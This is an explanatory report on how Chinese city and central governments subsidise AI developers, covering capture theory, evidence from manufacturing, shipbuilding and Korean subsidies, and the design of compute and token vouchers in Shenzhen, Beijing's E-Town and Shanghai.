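# State support for AI developers in China and the risk of protected monopolies

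## What a protected monopoly is, and who supports and regulates Chinese AI

Chinese companies that train AI models get help from several levels of government. City governments pay part of the cost of renting computing power, state-owned companies build data centres, and state-seeded investment funds buy shares in AI labs, the companies and institutes that train general-purpose models. The state also regulates these firms, and from 2020 to 2022 it ran a campaign of fines and investigations against the country's biggest internet companies. On one reading, China has found a way to support an industry without creating protected monopolies or letting firms write their own rules. This may be true of only some parts of the industry, because chips, data centres, models and consumer applications differ in who gets help and who competes.

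Public money can help a young firm survive the years when it has large costs and few customers, and the country ends up with an industry that no longer needs the help. In a familiar failure, the money instead goes to one well-connected firm, which then has less reason to improve and better access to the officials who write its rules. These outcomes are hard to tell apart early on because both begin with a subsidy and a growing company. The result depends a lot on how the government hands out the money and what it does when rivals appear.

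### Monopolies, champions and capture

A protected monopoly is a dominant firm that keeps its position because the state shields it from foreign or domestic rivals. A firm that dominates because customers like its product is not one, and neither is a subsidised firm with a dozen subsidised competitors.

A national champion is a firm that a government selects and backs to lead an industry, usually abroad as well as at home. China first tried systematically to cultivate champions after reorganising its ministries in 1998, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. That effort targeted state-owned enterprises under the slogan "grasp the large, release the small". Today's programmes are broad and include private firms. By 2025 the industry ministry had named 1,557 "Single Champions", manufacturers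 with a top-three global share in one niche product. One of them, the battery maker CATL, competes at home with BYD and several others. A champion can therefore face plenty of competition, and it becomes a protected monopoly only if the government also keeps competitors away.

Regulatory capture is what happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of its public purpose. The classic account is by the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), who argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. The mechanism, as ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, sums it up, is that a compact group of producers can organise, lobby and reward politicians far more easily than a mass of poorly informed consumers can. (The phrase itself came from others: Carrigan and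 Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that it appears nowhere in the article.)

Applying Stigler's theory to China calls for two cautions. First, a later critic in ProMarket thinks that Stigler "overclaims", and a rule can favour big firms even when nobody has captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, where proving a medicine safe and effective is expensive and large firms can afford it much more easily than small innovators. A demanding safety review for chatbots could have the same effect. Second, Stigler was writing about democracies, where politicians need votes, while Chinese officials need the approval of their superiors. Companies still lobby those officials, but the state also influences companies from within. DiPippo and colleagues cite a survey that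 found Communist Party units in half of private firms by 2018. A close tie between an agency and a company is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself, since the agency may be directing the company.

Chinese AI firms have had a good deal of protection from foreign rivals, which is different from protection from domestic ones. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, write that regulation and censorship shielded China's home market from the major Western companies in the late 2010s, and that this helped Chinese firms scale up fast. But a barrier at the border protects every Chinese firm, so it often doesn't create a monopoly. Stigler explained that the profits behind a tariff draw in new domestic producers, who compete those profits away. His exception was an industry that depends on a scarce domestic resource, such as oil-bearing land. In AI the nearest equivalent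 is probably advanced chips. If only a few firms can get them, a closed border could protect only those firms.

Protection from domestic rivals leads to monopoly more directly, and is what an established industry should want most. Stigler's example was American oil. Import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share cash with every newcomer. By this reasoning, a subsidy that any start-up can claim is less worrying than a licence or public contract that only one firm can get.

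### Who controls what

The Communist Party leadership sets priorities through commissions that rank above the ministries. It reserves some industries for state-owned enterprises, but AI is mostly not one of them. According to DiPippo and colleagues, state firms hold the capital-intensive and security-sensitive sectors, while private firms run fast-moving ones such as AI under political supervision.

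The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), created in 2003, is the central government's planning agency. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) made it the coordinator of the national programme for spreading AI through the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) draws up roadmaps for particular industries and awards the champion titles. By late 2024 it had also named about 14,600 smaller specialist firms "Little Giants", a title that brings credit, tax incentives and priority in public purchasing.

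The Ministry of Finance controls the central budget, which is under strain. DiPippo and colleagues put China's consolidated deficit at 9 percent of GDP in 2025. They find that the state is relying less on cash grants and more on investment funds, targeted credit and mandates, which push part of the cost onto banks and companies. Nobody has a firm total for this support. The two estimates they discuss, which cover every industry and not only AI, are at least 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019 and about 4 percent in 2023. Most of the gap comes from differences in method, because the higher one was calculated by putting a market value on cheap loans and land and assuming that unlisted firms get help at the same rate as listed ones.

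Two regulators matter most. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law, including against the large platforms. It also has a part in a review system meant to stop governments from distorting competition, but its reach there is limited. DiPippo and colleagues note that this system still runs through local officials, so the people who would have to object to a city's favours may well answer to that city. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began as the regulator of online content and now also covers data, algorithms and public AI services. Developers file their generative AI services with it. The Carnegie Endowment counted 64 services that completed this process in 2023 and 238 in 2024. This suggests that approval is fairly common, though the figures leave out anyone who gave up or never applied.

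City and provincial governments provide much of the support. They run development zones, investment vehicles and subsidy schemes, and their planning and industry departments answer mainly to local leaders, not to the ministries in Beijing. State-owned telecom operators supply infrastructure. China Telecom alone reported 563,000 data-centre cabinets at the end of 2023.

State support goes to the large platforms (chiefly Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Meituan) and to the independent labs, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. The platforms can pay for a lot themselves. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to the congressional testimony of the Brookings Institution's Chan (2026), although Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan reports that the start-ups, by contrast, lack computing power, partly because of US export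 controls on advanced chips and partly because they cannot raise enough capital. A government can provide or withhold chips, machine time and money, so officials have real influence over which companies survive.

### Why local officials compete for firms

Chinese mayors and provincial governors have a career incentive to attract AI companies. DiPippo and colleagues find that promotion still depends mainly on economic growth, even though Xi Jinping has added other measures to officials' evaluations. Projects that are visible to superiors, such as data centres and well-known labs, also help officials' careers. Officials follow national slogans when choosing which projects to pursue. For example, the Carnegie Endowment notes that after Beijing began promoting AI across the economy, the north-eastern industrial province of Liaoning announced that it would have an AI industry worth 100 billion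 yuan by 2027.

Xi has complained about the result. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he listed artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles as the things officials always propose, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" This leads to what Chinese policy debates call *neijuan*, or "involution", which is competition so intense that it destroys returns for all competitors.

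This rivalry seems mostly to reduce the risk of a protected monopoly. A founder turned down by one city can try another, and no single official chooses the national winner. But the rivalry can also prop up firms that should fail, because a city that has paid to attract a company has a strong incentive to keep it going and give it local contracts. Beijing now wants to limit the subsidy races through what it calls a unified national market, with common rules on procurement and competition. DiPippo and colleagues see a risk that tighter central control will suppress the local experiments behind earlier successes.

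### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

Policy has swung between encouragement and control. For the years up to early 2025, the dates and figures below come from the Carnegie Endowment.

- 2017: The government publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims at world leadership by 2030. Provinces and cities follow with research parks and subsidies. China's share of worldwide equity investment in AI start-ups jumps from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent.
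- 2020–22: Regulators turn on the large platforms. They halt the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and impose record fines.
- 2023: Chinese companies rush out language models after ChatGPT, released in November 2022, shows how far they have fallen behind. The economy is weak and Washington has just restricted chip exports. The CAC proposes very strict rules for generative AI in April and issues milder ones in July.
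- Early 2025: DeepSeek, a lab connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, releases its R1 model and matches the best American systems of the time. Local governments and state-owned enterprises hurry to adopt its models, while venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups falls by almost half year on year in the first quarter.
- August 2025: China's State Council issues the "AI Plus" guidance. It wants AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and promises finance, public procurement and affordable computing power.
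- March 2026: The legislature passes the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. It is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the chip controls, as the editors of DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) observe.

The Carnegie Endowment researchers see a cycle in this. China's leaders loosen the rules and pursue growth when they feel technologically behind, then reassert control when they feel strong. If that is right, the timing of the platform campaign had a lot to do with political confidence, and the campaign was not only competition policy.

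Some promises in China's new five-year plan could help newcomers compete, while others could strengthen leading companies. In EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to cut computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, which would help newcomers, and to strengthen regulation of the platforms' data and algorithms. It also promises to give enterprises more say in major national decisions on science and technology, and to give leading technology companies priority in building national research platforms. Giving leading companies a bigger voice could lead to capture, although governments also need to hear from the people who build the technology.

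### Four tests

Whether China has avoided protected monopolies in AI comes down to four questions, the first three about market structure and the last about capture.

1. Can new firms enter? Legal permission is only part of this. A newcomer also needs chips, capital, a filing with the CAC and some way of reaching customers, and an established rival may control one of those.
2. Is support spread across firms? The number of recipients can mislead here. A fund may hold shares in hundreds of companies and still have most of its money in two.
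3. Do weak firms exit? If they merge, close or give up training models, then support has not become a guarantee. If cities keep them alive, the result is waste more than monopoly, but it still means that the state is deciding who stays in the market.
4. Do regulators act against the interests of powerful firms? A large fine counts for something. It counts for less if the firm keeps its market position afterwards, or if the aim was political. DiPippo and colleagues judge that some of the 2020–22 cases dealt with real market problems and that the campaign also curtailed the autonomy of private companies.

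One layer of the AI industry can be closer to a protected monopoly than another. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic makers had 41 percent, according to figures Chan cites. US export controls account for some of that shift, so not all of it is due to Chinese protection. But Huawei made roughly half of the domestic makers' sales, which makes Chinese AI chipmaking much more concentrated than language models, where many companies release their own.

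## When subsidies strengthen competition and when they protect incumbents

Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, found that Chinese manufacturers were more productive where officials spread support widely among an industry's firms than where a few firms got most of it. Their data end in 2007, long before the current AI industry existed, and other studies of subsidies in China and South Korea report less encouraging results.

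### Why shared support can make rivals innovate

Aghion and his co-authors describe two strong firms choosing between two markets, one with more room for technical improvement. Without any policy, the firms often take one market each, because a firm with a market to itself can charge more. A tax break open to every firm in the market with more room for improvement can bring both of them into it. Neither then earns much unless it cuts its costs below the other's.

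An example using their model and invented numbers shows how this changes the reward for innovating. Suppose customers spend a fixed 900 yuan on a product. One firm can make a unit for 60 yuan, small outside firms can make one for 75, and an innovation would cut the first firm's cost to 40.

- Alone in its market, the firm charges 75 yuan, sells 12 units and earns 180 yuan. With the innovation it earns 420, so innovating is worth 240.
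- Against an equal rival, the price falls to 60 and the firm earns nothing. With the innovation it can undercut the rival at just about 60, sell 15 units and earn 300. Innovating is worth 300.
- If the two rivals collude, they charge 75 and earn 90 each. With the innovation one firm takes the whole market and earns 300, so innovating is worth only 210.

Putting two firms in the same market therefore raises the reward for innovating, but only if they compete. If a government supports both firms and they then agree on prices, it may get less innovation than if it had left them in separate markets.

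A tax break for only one of two firms in separate markets does not lead them to compete. That firm gets richer, but the other still has no reason to enter its market.

In the model, the support is a share of profits after research costs, so it doesn't make research cheaper, and all of the benefit comes from putting rivals in the same market. Real support for AI often does make research cheaper, for example by paying for computing time. A subsidised lab might therefore innovate more even without a rival, though it would have less reason to pass the gains on to its customers.

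### Measuring competition and the spread of subsidies

The Lerner index measures how far a firm can charge above its costs:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

The Lerner index is the gap between a product's price and its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by the price. A company that charges 10 yuan for a part with a marginal cost of 8 yuan has an index of 0.2. Under perfect competition, the price falls to marginal cost and the index is zero. Researchers rarely observe marginal cost, so Aghion and colleagues estimated the index by subtracting the cost of capital from operating profits and dividing the result by sales. They then subtracted the index from one, so that a higher number means more competition. The average in their data was 0.988, which implies that most Chinese manufacturing industries had almost no excess profit.

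For the spread of subsidies they used a Herfindahl index, which economists normally apply to market shares. It adds up the squares of each firm's share of the total support:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose a city has 100 million yuan for its AI companies. If one company gets everything, H, the sum of the squared shares, is 1² = 1, and the dispersion, 1 − H, is zero. If ten companies get 10 million each, H is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the dispersion is 0.9. If one company gets 91 million and nine others get 1 million each, H is about 0.83 and the dispersion is only 0.17, so the city is close to backing a single company even though ten receive money.

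### What the manufacturing data showed

Aghion and colleagues used National Bureau of Statistics data on medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They excluded firms with foreign or majority state ownership, which left about 1.07 million yearly observations. They studied how subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs related to total factor productivity, or how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, capital and materials. They compared each firm with itself in other years.

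| Type of support | Average dispersion in the data | Productivity gain if support goes from fully concentrated to fully dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | 0.57 | 3.1–4.1% |
| Tax holidays | 0.87 | 8.6–10.3% |
| Cheap loans | 0.85 | 5.7–8.5% |

If the main estimate for subsidies (3.9 percent) held for the imaginary city, ten equal grants would be associated with productivity about 3.5 percent higher than one large grant, a useful but modest difference. The estimate roughly tripled when Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to support for young firms, but did not rise when they gave more weight to support for large firms. Including newcomers among the recipients therefore seems to matter a lot.

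The evidence was weaker for the other half of their theory, that support works better in industries that are already competitive. They found no detectable effect from targeting subsidies at these industries and a small benefit from targeting tax holidays. Tariffs aimed at competitive industries were associated with lower productivity, the opposite of what the theory predicts. China wasn't targeting its subsidies this way in any case, since the correlation between an industry's initial competitiveness and its subsidies was only 0.03.

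The main difficulty for any study like this is that officials don't hand out money at random. They may favour firms that are already doing well, or rescue firms that are failing. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues calculated how widely support was spread among all the *other* firms in each firm's industry. (If ten firms get equal grants, each firm's nine rivals each hold a ninth of the remaining money, which gives a dispersion of 0.89.) They also measured competition at the start of the period, before firms could respond to the policies. These steps stop a successful firm's own large grant from driving the result. But a city might still spread money widely because a local industry is booming, and an industry with many firms might have both more dispersed subsidies and tougher competition, so the 3.9 percent is better read as a carefully measured association than as a proven effect.

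However, evenly spread subsidies were associated with slightly less movement of market share towards more productive firms, probably because grants to every firm also help weak firms keep their customers. Subsidies tilted towards young firms were associated with more movement. These shifts in market share made up only about 5 percent of productivity growth in the data, so the loss in productivity growth was small, but the finding is directly relevant to whether weak firms exit.

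Aghion and colleagues also argue, without testing it, that firms will lobby less for support they have to share, because they expect less profit from it. Stigler's oil refiners, who preferred quotas to cash, fit this pattern. If they are right, spreading support among firms would reduce the risk of regulatory capture as well as monopoly.

### When the money goes to the wrong firms

Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Direct government subsidies to listed companies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year over that period. The money tended to go to companies that were larger and more profitable but less productive, and their productivity afterwards was slightly lower. Even grants for research and innovation did not measurably raise productivity. Subsidies were associated with somewhat higher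 employment in the same year, which suggests that officials used them partly to support jobs.

The researchers also interviewed managers and consultants in three eastern cities. Companies there increasingly relied on brokers, who found suitable programmes, filled in the forms and took a share of the money. A manager could have only a vague idea of what a subsidy was for, and a firm could collect it without changing its plans.

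These results conflict with one finding in the earlier study, where subsidized firms were about 1 percent more productive. Different samples may explain part of the conflict. Aghion and colleagues left out majority state-owned firms, while by one count that Branstetter and colleagues cite, state-owned enterprises received 70 percent of listed companies' subsidies in 2015. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive and don't claim to have proved that subsidies lowered productivity. They also didn't test whether it matters how many rivals share the support. But their results cast doubt on whether Chinese officials generally know which companies to back.

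In shipbuilding, officials supported almost every shipyard. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that Chinese shipyards received 624 billion yuan in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, in an industry with revenue of about 1,360 billion yuan. The government didn't publish the amounts, so the researchers inferred them from how shipyards' costs and decisions changed once the policies began. About 431 billion yuan of the subsidies helped new firms enter, through cheap coastal land and quick licences.

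The researchers estimate that 143 firms entered Chinese shipbuilding with the subsidies and that 64 would have entered without them. Concentration fell by more than half, the opposite of what happens under a protected monopoly. But many of the new yards were small and inefficient, and they often stood idle after the financial crisis. Over the long run, each yuan of subsidy produced only 0.18 yuan of additional profit for Chinese shipbuilders. When the researchers simulated each kind of support on its own, the return per yuan was 0.32 yuan for entry subsidies, 0.50 for production subsidies and 0.74 for investment subsidies.

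Profits understate the benefits of a policy that increases competition, because competition lowers profits. Shipowners worldwide gained about 290 billion yuan from cheaper ships, but few of them were Chinese, and counting the Chinese owners' gains raises the long-run return only from 0.18 to 0.24 yuan per yuan of subsidy. Chinese AI companies probably have a larger share of their customers at home than shipbuilders did, so lower AI prices would benefit China more.

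In 2009 the Chinese government stopped approving new shipyards. It later drew up a "White List" of yards that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues simulated an ideal version that supported only the 56 most profitable yards. The return was 71 percent, compared with 37 percent if every yard got support. But only 31 of the 56 yards they examined on the government's list were also on their simulated list, and the government's list favoured state-owned firms. Barwick and colleagues suggest poor information and regulatory capture as possible reasons for the government's choices.

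Narrower support did better here, which is compatible with Aghion and colleagues' findings if a government should be selective about quality and still back many rivals. Even the narrower support went to 56 recipients, which with equal shares would give a dispersion of about 0.98. In the shipbuilding simulations, support with an end date also did better, with the best results at three to five years, because permanent subsidies keep inefficient firms in business.

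Fang, Li and Lu, in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to classify government policy documents and linked them to data on firms. They found industry-wide overcapacity and wasteful duplication between places. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary of this research, *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, companies had lower revenues, profits and productivity in cities that imitated other cities' policy choices. Copying is a worry for AI too, because many provinces have chosen to support it.

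Overcapacity and monopoly affect output differently and call for different remedies. In *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that industrial policy lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2 percent by misallocating labour and capital. They find that subsidies tend to cause excess production, while trade and regulatory barriers limit production. Chinese shipbuilding plainly fit the pattern of excess production, whereas a protected monopoly should produce too little and charge too much.

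### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

From 1973 to 1979, South Korea's government promoted steel, shipbuilding, petrochemicals and other heavy industries with tax breaks, cheap long-term loans and new industrial complexes. Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, compared the industries and regions the government chose with the rest. Output grew much faster in the chosen ones, but the number of plants did not, because the growth came largely from big new plants. The top tenth of plants produced 65 percent of value added in the chosen industries and regions in 1968 and 93 percent in 1978, while their share elsewhere stayed near 82 percent.

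The average plant in the chosen industries and regions became more productive, but productivity in those industries as a whole rose no more than in others. Kim and colleagues infer that labour and capital were accumulating in plants that didn't make the best use of them. They base this on the gaps between plants in revenue per unit of input, which should be small if every plant can get capital on similar terms. They calculate that productivity in the chosen industries and regions would have been about 40 percent higher in 1980 if these gaps had not widened relative to the rest of the economy.

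They suspect that favouritism towards the *chaebol*, Korea's large family-run business groups, had much to do with it, although they lacked the ownership data to check. In their example, the president favoured Hyundai's founder with contracts for bridges, dams and roads, and Hyundai's construction company then funded its carmaker until the carmaker could compete. A large Chinese platform can support its AI lab in much the same way, so help for the parent may reach the lab without appearing in any AI programme.

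Korea's policy shows that a country can build successful companies and still waste a great deal through concentration. The chosen industries became much more important suppliers to the rest of manufacturing, and Kim and colleagues attribute over a third of the sector's productivity growth in the 1970s to that change. *South Korea's Industrial Policy*, a digest from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a firm with an average credit subsidy had 8.6 percent higher annual sales growth from 1982 to 2009 than a comparable firm without one.

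### What carries over to AI

The case for spreading support probably carries over best to companies that build applications on existing models. There are many of them, they need relatively little capital, and they can adapt open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to use. A small grant can therefore be enough to bring in another serious competitor.

Training a leading model is different because so much of the cost comes before the first sale. Suppose a competitive training run costs 50 million yuan (an invented figure). The city's 100 million could pay for two runs, while ten grants of 10 million would each cover only a fifth of one. The city would then have to concentrate its support to some degree to get any competition at all. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that China's market was large enough for firms in most industries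 to reach an efficient size. They leave industries with stronger economies of scale to later research.

A subsidy's effect on competition also depends on whether the recipient could have funded the work itself. Alibaba can finance its own training, so giving it another grant adds little competition. The same grant to an independent lab could keep a competitor in the market. In that case, one large grant might do more for competition than ten small ones.

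A shipyard with more money could buy more steel, but an AI lab with more money may not be able to buy more advanced chips, because they are scarce. If the supply is fixed, grants to every lab could mostly raise the price of chips and benefit whoever sells or already owns them. If ten labs received equal grants, the dispersion of grants would be 0.9. But if two of those labs held all the usable chips in equal amounts, the dispersion of chips would be only 0.5, which would be a better measure of who can compete.

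In one respect, the case for subsidies is stronger for AI than it was for shipbuilding. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards learned from each other or cut costs with practice, because the technology was mature. AI labs learn a lot from rivals' published models and methods, so support for a lab that publishes its work also helps its competitors. Chipmakers share less, and chipmaking is the part of the Chinese industry with the fewest strong domestic firms. Aghion and colleagues note that South Korea made subsidised firms compete on world markets, which is one way to put pressure on a company that faces little competition at home.

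The main study's age seriously limits how well it applies to AI. Average Chinese tariffs fell from about 20 to 10 percent between 1998 and 2007, so foreign competition was increasing while subsidies spread, whereas American AI companies face barriers in China today. Aghion and colleagues also measured mostly cheaper ways to make existing goods, while AI labs compete largely by making better ones. The policy tools have changed too. Stanford FSI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy* reports that, in policy data from Fang and his co-authors, research support and equity investment were more strongly linked to productivity growth than other tools were, while cash and land subsidies were associated with more market entry and investment. If that holds for AI, an average across all subsidies would hide considerable differences between them.

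### Repeating the test for AI

A researcher who wanted to repeat the test would need at least the following:

- **Support for each firm in each year.** Listed companies have had to disclose cash subsidies since 2007, but unlisted ones don't, and companies usually leave out cheap loans, equity and discounted computing. An equity stake should count as a subsidy only to the extent that its terms are better than a private investor would offer.
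- **Access to chips.** This means machine hours on each type of chip, including the chips that a firm rents or gets from a parent company.
- **Prices and marginal costs.** Labs often charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes. A lab that sells tokens below cost has a negative Lerner index, which would look like extreme competition. It could be a price war between equals, or a subsidised firm trying to drive out the others.
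- **Output adjusted for quality.** Ordinary productivity figures use sales, so they can fall when a lab cuts its prices, even if its models have improved. The cost of reaching a fixed score on a fixed test would be more informative.
- **Similar firms without support.** Branstetter and colleagues describe two sets of studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms. Researchers who matched recipients with similar firms found benefits for patents, sales and productivity. Others used the programme's internal records to compare firms close to the cut-off for a grant, and found no benefit for survival, patents or venture funding. Records of rejected applicants would allow the same comparison for computing subsidies.

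There are too few AI labs for a study like the one on manufacturing, which had about a million observations. There are enough application companies to compare across cities, but for labs and chipmakers, researchers will probably have to follow individual firms before and after they get support, or study one form of support at a time, as some have done with government venture capital in AI.

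## Compute vouchers: how cities pay part of a firm's computing bill

A compute voucher is a local-government credit that pays part of a firm's bill for rented chips and machine time. In design, it is close to the shared support that Aghion and colleagues favour, because many firms can claim it and each still pays some of its own costs. How much it helps newcomers depends on rules such as the smallest bill that qualifies, the most that one firm can claim and which suppliers the city approves.

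Cities run the schemes, but the central government supported the idea early. *From Vouchers to Visas*, by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that the NDRC encouraged vouchers in guidance after a December 2023 meeting. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* dates the policy a year later, but the earlier date is probably right because the article also describes a pilot in Chengdu that began in 2023.

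### A voucher in Shenzhen, step by step

Shenzhen calls its compute vouchers "training vouchers". The city's science and technology innovation bureau published the terms in its *Guide to Applying for Shenzhen Training Vouchers* (2025), and the rules for getting paid in its *Guide to Redeeming Shenzhen Training Vouchers* (2026).

1. The bureau decides how much it can spend. It doesn't fix the number of vouchers, but the total has to fit within the city's annual research budget.
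2. It approves providers. Its *Guide to Registering as a Service Provider* (2025) sets no limit on how many can join. Each must operate in Shenzhen, hold a telecom licence, keep logs of computing use and offer at least 300 petaflops of computing power, roughly what a thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips can supply.
3. A firm signs a contract with an approved provider and applies for a voucher. It must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting computing power to train models or test the results. The application includes audited accounts, a tax certificate and the degree or professional certificates of three team members. The bureau allows itself 60 working days to decide.
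4. The firm uses the machines and pays its own share of the bill. The voucher covers up to 50 percent, or 60 percent if the firm is less than a year old, with a limit of 10 million yuan per firm per year.
5. When the work is finished, the provider claims the rest from the city. It has to submit invoices, records of the computing work and evidence of what the firm trained. The provider and the firm cannot have ownership ties, and an unused voucher lapses with the contract.

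In Shenzhen the provider waits for the city's money, which helps firms that are short of cash. Firms in Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area, known as E-Town, have to pay first and claim the money back later. E-Town's *Guide to Compute Vouchers for the First Half of 2026* requires proof of payment, and firms could claim only from 31 August to 20 September. A start-up that paid for chips in January therefore had to wait at least seven months to get any of its money back.

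Some local subsidies go to the builders of computing centres instead of their users. The Shenzhen district of Qianhai, under its management bureau's *Certain Measures* (2024), pays companies that build computing centres or scheduling platforms 5 percent of what they invested in the previous year, up to 20 million yuan in total per platform. Projects must be worth at least 100 million yuan to qualify. The measures include no compute voucher, and the subsidy helps a start-up only if the builder passes on the savings.

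### One firm's bill

The rule in Shenzhen comes down to a short formula for any bill of 500,000 yuan or more:

Voucher = the smaller of (rate × bill) and 10 million yuan

Suppose a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days, the quantities in a sample claim that Shanghai's economy and information technology commission attached to its *Notice on Applying for "Moulding Shanghai" Subsidies* (2026). At an invented price of 10 yuan per chip per hour, the bill is

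128 × 90 × 24 × 10 = 2,764,800 yuan

Without a voucher, the firm pays the full bill. With a standard Shenzhen voucher it pays 1,382,400 yuan, or 1,105,920 yuan if it is less than a year old. In E-Town, where vouchers cover 30 percent, the same firm would pay about 1.94 million yuan.

The discount changes a lot with the size of the bill. For a firm more than a year old in Shenzhen:

| Yearly bill (yuan) | Voucher | Firm pays | Share covered |
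|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 0% |
| 2.76 million | 1.38 million | 1.38 million | 50% |
| 20 million | 10 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 90 million | 10% |

Mid-sized users benefit most from the vouchers. A company with a huge computing bill gets a small discount, which suits a scheme meant to help challengers, but a very small team gets nothing.

These sums also assume that providers don't raise their prices. If vouchers increased demand and pushed the price from 10 to 12 yuan, the firm with 128 chips would lose a fifth of its saving. The team with the 400,000-yuan bill, which couldn't claim the subsidy, would have to pay 480,000 yuan. Such price rises are most likely when chips are scarce. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in June 2026, describes a compute shortage and rising cloud prices in China that year.

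### From the 2024 schemes to token vouchers

Cities offered the early vouchers in response to a chip shortage. In 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 (about 1 to 2 million yuan), according to China Economic Review's *China offers AI 'vouchers' to start-ups*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. US export controls had tightened, and internet companies with cloud businesses were cancelling contracts with start-ups to keep the chips for themselves. A voucher could help a start-up pay another supplier's higher price, but it couldn't prevent these cancellations.

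Shenzhen's rules have since become more generous and less focused on small firms. Under the bureau's 2024 application guide, a small or medium-sized firm could claim up to 3 million yuan a year and a larger one only 2 million. By 2025 the limit was 10 million for everyone. The 500,000-yuan minimum, which in 2024 applied only to new firms seeking the 60 percent rate, now applied to all applicants, so the smallest projects no longer qualified.

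Cities have also started to subsidise the use of existing models. A model voucher pays part of the cost of using another company's model, and a token voucher does the same where the seller charges by the token. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that many cities and provinces began issuing model vouchers in 2024. In its 2026 notice, Shanghai offers compute vouchers, model vouchers (which it also calls token vouchers) and "corpus vouchers" for buying training data. The city invites applications from AI developers and from organisations that use AI in areas such as finance, education, healthcare and transport.

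The shift follows a rise in China's daily token use, from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures in a June 2026 Xinhua report on cheaper computing power. E-Town sets aside 100 million yuan a year for vouchers that cover up to half of a firm's bill for using AI models, to a limit of 5 million yuan, according to its *Guide to AI Model Vouchers for the First Half of 2026*. Shenzhen's industry and information technology bureau covers up to 30 percent, normally to a limit of 1 million yuan.

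Model vouchers affect competition differently from compute vouchers. The buyer chooses the model, so the money can reach several labs without an official picking one. But a lab with many customers will collect more of it than a new lab with few. Shenzhen and E-Town also pay only for models filed with the CAC, so a developer that hasn't filed its model doesn't benefit from the subsidised demand.

Competition can cut costs by more than a voucher does. Xinhua reports that DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent, a saving customers received without applying. The Shenzhen and E-Town model vouchers save customers 30 to 50 percent.

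### Budgets and rates in 2026

Shanghai has the largest voucher budget of the cities discussed here, but sources disagree on its size. Tom's Hardware and *When Computing Power Becomes a Consumer Voucher* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, both put it at 600 million yuan. GMT8 Press (2026), reporting from a city investment conference in March, puts it at 1 billion yuan a year. Tom's Hardware also reports that the vouchers cover up to 80 percent of the cost of renting computing power. The city's notice announces four rounds of applications for 2026 but doesn't give a rate.

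The figures for Wuhan and Guiyang come from Huxiu. Wuhan is issuing 100 million yuan in compute vouchers. Jiang'an, one of its districts, has a separate fund of 50 million yuan a year, including 10 million for token vouchers, 10 million for compute vouchers and 5 million for model vouchers. The rest goes to data, demonstration projects, an online token platform and a community for one-person AI companies. The district expects its subsidies and cheap green electricity to lower firms' computing costs by 30 to 40 percent. In April 2026, Guiyang began offering 140 million yuan to firms from anywhere in China to cover up to 30 percent of their computing costs. If every firm received the full 30 percent, the money would support about 467 million yuan of computing.

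The central government also has a plan to make AI computing cheaper and easier for small firms to get, which the MIIT released on 2 April 2026, according to Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026). The ministry aims to have a general computing service by the end of 2028 that reaches firms in at least 10 of the 15 industry categories officials use to classify small businesses, according to GMT8 Press's summary of the notice.

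The ministry wants telecom operators and computing companies to help supply small firms with computing power, and it encourages pools dedicated to those firms. It also proposes "computing power banks" and "computing power supermarkets", according to The Manila Times (2026). In Shanghai, the data bureau and telecom regulator's *Call for the First Computing Ecosystem Partners* (2026) cites the ministry's notice and asks suppliers to connect their machines to a city platform where users can rent them. A small firm with a voucher still has to find someone with chips to rent, a problem that reserving or pooling machines addresses.

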